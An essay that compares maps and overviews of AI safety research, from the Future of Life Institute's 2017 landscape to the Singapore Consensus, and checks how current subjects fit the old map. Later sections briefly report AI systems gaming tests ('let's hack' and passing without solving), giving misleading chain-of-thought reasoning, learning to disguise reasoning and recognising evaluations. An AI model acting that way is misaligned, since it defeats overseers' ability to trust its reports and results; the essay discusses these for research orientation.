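The 2023 map moved to AISafety.com, and *Map of AI Safety v2* (Robertson, 2025) announced a redesigned version on 15 April 2025. The new map sorts organisations, programmes and projects into 16 categories, including funding, career support, governance, and conceptual and empirical research. The same entries appear below the map as a searchable list, and a "graveyard" holds projects that have ended. Anyone can suggest a correction, and the maintainers were still updating the map in March 2026.

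A newcomer can use a map of organisations to find a training programme or a funder, which the 2017 map doesn't help with at all. They can't use it to learn what conceptual research is about or whether they would like it. A map of organisations is also much easier to maintain than a map of ideas, because almost anyone can check whether an organisation still exists, but only a specialist can judge whether a paragraph on logical uncertainty is still right.

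*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by the research consultancy Arb Research, covers both people and ideas. It is the third in an annual series that lists research agendas people are actively pursuing. The entry on unlearning (removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model) is typical. It explains that the work might help because erasing dangerous knowledge after training is much cheaper than retraining. It also names researchers and funders, estimates that 10 to 50 people work on the subject full time, and links to 18 recent outputs and a critique of how researchers measure success. Mallah's entries also explain how the work might help and give references, but they don't list researchers or funders, estimate how many people work on a subject, or link to critiques.

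For the 2025 edition, the compilers gathered more than 3,000 links, used a language model for a first sort and then chose about 800 by hand, up from about 300 in the 2024 edition and about 200 in the 2023 edition. They spent roughly two hours on each entry and admitted that they weren't specialists in most of the subjects, so the entries are useful mainly as leads. They also thought the result was still too long to read.

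Many of the review's entries end with a "see also" list that doesn't explain the links. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) connects agendas to the problems they are meant to solve. It lists 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values and only six for corrigibility. These counts give a newcomer a rough idea of where researchers have put their effort, though a low count could mean a problem is neglected or that people have tried it and given up.

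The structure changes from year to year. In 2025 the compilers changed their main division from controlling systems versus understanding them to "black-box" methods, which work on a model's behaviour, versus "white-box" methods, which examine its internals. No 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December.

### Maps computed from papers

Other groups have tried to derive categories from the papers themselves. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) complained that earlier catalogues left out relevant sources, fell out of date and weren't machine-readable. They collected papers, forum posts, blogs, books and transcripts, and based their map on the two largest orderly sources: 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site for researchers, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv.

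A language model trained on scientific papers turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divided the articles into groups so that each article was close to the centre of its own group. Someone has to choose the number of groups in advance, and Kirchner and colleagues settled on five after comparing how well different numbers fitted the data. They named the groups by looking at who published most in each, then checked the names against the most common words:

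- Agent alignment (567 articles) is about systems that act in an environment, usually ones that learn by trial and error.
- Alignment foundations (988) is about the basic concepts and mathematics.
- Tool alignment (593) is about systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- AI governance (383) is about the politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI.
- Value alignment (670) is about working out what people want and keeping systems from acting against it.

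Foundations and value alignment are also prominent in Mallah's map, which is some evidence that they are real divisions in the field and not just one person's choice. The five groups include one for governance, which Mallah left out, but none that corresponds to his Verification or Security.

Kirchner and colleagues called their method unbiased, and it is in the sense that nobody decided where each article should go, but people still chose the sources, the number of groups and the names. The choice of sources matters a great deal. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) used only peer-reviewed papers and grouped terms that often occur together in their titles and abstracts. This produced four clusters: social concerns such as trust and accountability, the safe control of agents in uncertain surroundings, machine learning methods, and cybersecurity. Foundations and value alignment have no cluster.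 A newcomer would get a very different idea of the field from each of these two maps.

More recent projects give language models a larger role. The closest to FLI's web page is the *AI Alignment Research Graph*, which won a hackathon in August 2024. Its makers used a language model to sort papers into topics, which visitors can explore in an interactive graph with short summaries of the research. The makers' to-do list still included running the sorting program on their whole collection, so the graph may cover only part of it. *Alignment graph* describes a pipeline that downloads papers, groups them and labels the groups automatically. Another tool, *LLM taxonomy generator for research*, used language models to build a tree of topics from more than 3,000 papers.

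A searchable database may be more useful than any of these to someone starting a project. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes one built by a former trader new to the field, who couldn't find a good way to search for datasets or for papers that used a particular technique. The author began with about 350 safety papers and collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then read and tagged the ones it classified with high confidence as being about safety. The database now has nearly 4,000 papers, most of which the author thought weren't substantive. Claude also scored the papers for novelty and applicability, but the author advised against relying heavily on the scores.

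Computers can clearly handle the number of papers, but they seem to be worse at finding categories that help a reader. The 2025 shallow review used handmade categories after trying automated clustering, which its compilers thought didn't work very well. Automation also doesn't guarantee that a map will be kept up to date. These maps depend on sources such as large public collections of alignment writing, and a maintainer of one admitted in a comment on the Claude database that its public copy was out of date and that the maintainer was the main bottleneck.

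### Overviews by experts

Experts have also continued to write conventional overviews. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, summarised work on AGI safety and matched up the problems in different groups' agendas, much as MIRI's 2016 chart had done. It is a better introduction than a tree of topics for someone who wants to read from start to finish, but it is only a year newer than Mallah's map.

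In 2025, a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley wrote a much shorter overview. It divides the field into 31 topics in eight groups and gives each about a line of description, with some examples. The entry on scalable oversight mentions debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. The postdoc warned that the list probably favoured familiar areas, and asked for corrections. A newcomer can get a sense of the whole field from it in a few minutes, which isn't possible with a map of 228 nodes, but it has almost nothing on how the topics relate to each other.

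The largest expert effort is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It has a direct connection to the 2017 map through Mallah, who was a contributor, and its planning committee included Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote FLI's 2015 priorities paper. The committee drafted the text, more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in April 2025, and several rounds of revision followed. *The Singapore Consensus* uses "verification" and "validation" as the 2015 paper did. It notes that researchers used many incompatible definitions and does not claim that its own are better.

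The second edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), came out in July 2026 with contributors from 13 countries. Mallah isn't on the list this time. It keeps the same definitions, but the words cover different work from the branches of the 2017 map:

- Verification now includes interpretability, which Mallah put under Control, and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), which Mallah put under Security.
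- Validation, more than half of Mallah's map, shares one short section with specification, the work of defining how a system should behave.
- Control means monitoring a finished system and intervening when necessary. Mallah's Control branch also covers designing agents that accept correction in the first place.

A reader who learns these terms from the 2017 map will therefore recognise them in current documents but may look for a topic in the wrong place.

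Unlike Mallah, the Singapore writers say what they think matters most. They open each main part with recent developments and the research these call for. For most topics they also list advantages and challenges, which someone deciding what to work on needs to know. They acknowledge, for example, that mathematical guarantees of safety aren't yet practical for the most capable systems, and that it is unclear how much interpretability adds to simpler methods.

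Unlike CLAIS, the organisers managed to agree on a text, probably because they attempted less and had more help. They produced a document instead of adaptive software. They started from a committee's draft in 2025, and for the second edition they had three lead writers and a secretariat with staff from Singapore's government, FLI and Concordia AI. As with the CLAIS plan, the need for broad agreement probably leaves little room for unusual ideas.

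| Overview | What it shows | Who made it | Size | Upkeep | Judges importance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Research topics | One author, with comments from fifteen people | 228 topics | None since January 2017 | Only in scattered remarks |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Groups of similar articles | An algorithm, with names chosen by people | 5 groups | One analysis, in 2022 | No |
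| Arb Research | Active research agendas | A small team, with help from a language model | About 800 links | Yearly, 2023 to 2025 | Gives critiques and staff estimates |
| Robertson | Organisations and programmes | Maintainers, with public suggestions | 16 categories | Continuing in 2026 | No |
| Berkeley postdoc's taxonomy | Research topics | One author, with public comments | 31 topics | One version, in 2025 | No |
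| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Research priorities | More than 100 contributors | 4 main areas | Second edition in 2026 | Yes |

### Looking up today's subjects in the 2017 map

Someone who opens the 2017 map today will probably look for a few subjects they have already heard of, and some will be easier to find than others.

Training on human ratings later became the standard way to turn a language model into a chatbot. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. The Future of Life Institute's landscape document describes the basic idea well. A person evaluates a system's actions, and the system learns a reward function from those evaluations and tries to act in ways the person would rate highly. The description is in a node called Human Judgement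 Learner, a name that a newcomer is unlikely to search for. The node is one of ten small entries under Scalable Oversight, and nothing about it suggests that it will matter more than the other nine, which Mallah could hardly have known in January 2017. By 2025, Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people were working on training from human ratings and related ways of adjusting a model's output.

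The study of a network's internal representations is easier to find on the map. It is in Transparency of Whiteboxes, under Monitoring in the Control branch. Mallah rightly called understanding these representations "a large need" for deep learning, but the methods listed there are now outdated. Many involve models that are easier to read from the start, such as Bayesian networks and lists of rules, or pictures of which parts of a network matter for a classification. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability now try to work out the computations inside a network.

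The map doesn't include monitoring a model's written reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and an overseer can read these for signs that the model is cheating or planning something harmful. The closest idea in the landscape document, under Interpretability of Blackboxes, is a suggestion that developers train a system to give both an answer and a report to help its operator evaluate the answer. A chain of thought can reveal things that a model wouldn't put in such a report, because the model uses it to reach the answer rather than writing it for the operator.

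The map doesn't include chain-of-thought monitoring, a serious omission for anyone using it now. The Singapore AI Safety Institute edition lists keeping written reasoning honest and readable as a priority, because a chain of thought doesn't always show faithfully how a model reached its answer. Models have given a logical argument for an answer that they had taken from a hint they weren't supposed to use. Training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning can make the problem worse, since the model may learn to disguise what it is doing. Mallah anticipated a general form of this problem in the node Adversarial Transparency, warning that a system's "explanatory function may become gameable", so a careful reader of the map would understand the danger.

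### What has shrunk and what has grown

Some of the largest areas of the 2017 map have almost disappeared from recent overviews. Foundations had 27 topics on the map, but agent foundations is only one of 31 topics in the Berkeley postdoc's taxonomy, and the 2026 Singapore edition has no section on it. Most current work is about language models and agents built from them, where the mathematics of ideal reasoners has had little direct use so far. The drop in coverage doesn't mean that anyone has solved the problems.

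The 52 topics under Increasing Contextual Awareness are less well represented in the later overviews. Neither overview has a heading for common sense or realistic models of the world, probably because language models learn a lot of both from their training text. Distributional shift and the combination of neural networks with symbolic methods each appear as a single topic in the postdoc's list. Reward hacking is still included, and the Singapore writers can now cite real cases, including a system that generated the words "let's hack" and then passed its programming tests without solving the problems.

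Testing has grown the most. Mallah's map has one node for it at the end of Validation and some entries on software testing elsewhere. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) divides it into a family of agendas, with 34 papers on testing for particular abilities or tendencies, 13 on how well systems act alone and 11 on what models understand about themselves and their situation. The Singapore Consensus also discusses models that recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. Misuse, which Mallah covered in three sentences, now makes up much of its list of priorities, from cyberattacks to sexual images made without consent.

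### Hand-made, computed or agreed

The best argument for a fixed, hand-made map is that a person can explain why topics are linked. An algorithm can place two topics close together because papers about them use similar words, but that doesn't tell a reader that one problem has to be solved before the other. Mallah often explained links in that way. One person also wrote all the entries, so a term usually means the same thing throughout and a reader can follow an idea from one branch to another. The later overviews are more current, but none explains its connections in nearly as much detail.

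The strongest argument against the map is its age. It is incomplete and also misleading, because its nodes have no dates and a beginner can't tell which have held up. Keeping it current would also be a far bigger job now than when Mallah compiled it, citing 489 works. By one count, safety papers made up 0.3% of the papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026. No single author could read all of this work and summarize every topic fairly.

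The alternatives to Mallah's map also depend on somebody's choices, so the complaint that it is one author's view carries less weight. Computed maps depend on which papers their makers collect, and the Singapore Consensus depends on who drafts it and who attends. Readers of Mallah's map at least know whose judgement they are relying on.

A hand-made map can be updated. People choose and correct the contents of both the AISafety.com map and the shallow review, and both have stayed reasonably current. Explained links are harder to maintain than lists, because a new topic may need links to dozens of old ones, each with its own explanation. Language models already do a first sort for the shallow review, and could perhaps draft these links for specialists to check.

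There is still demand for maps that link areas of research. The recent *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* is a hand-drawn overview meant to help newcomers. Its author had spent six to twelve months learning about the field and knew of no single overview of the work and how its parts fit together.
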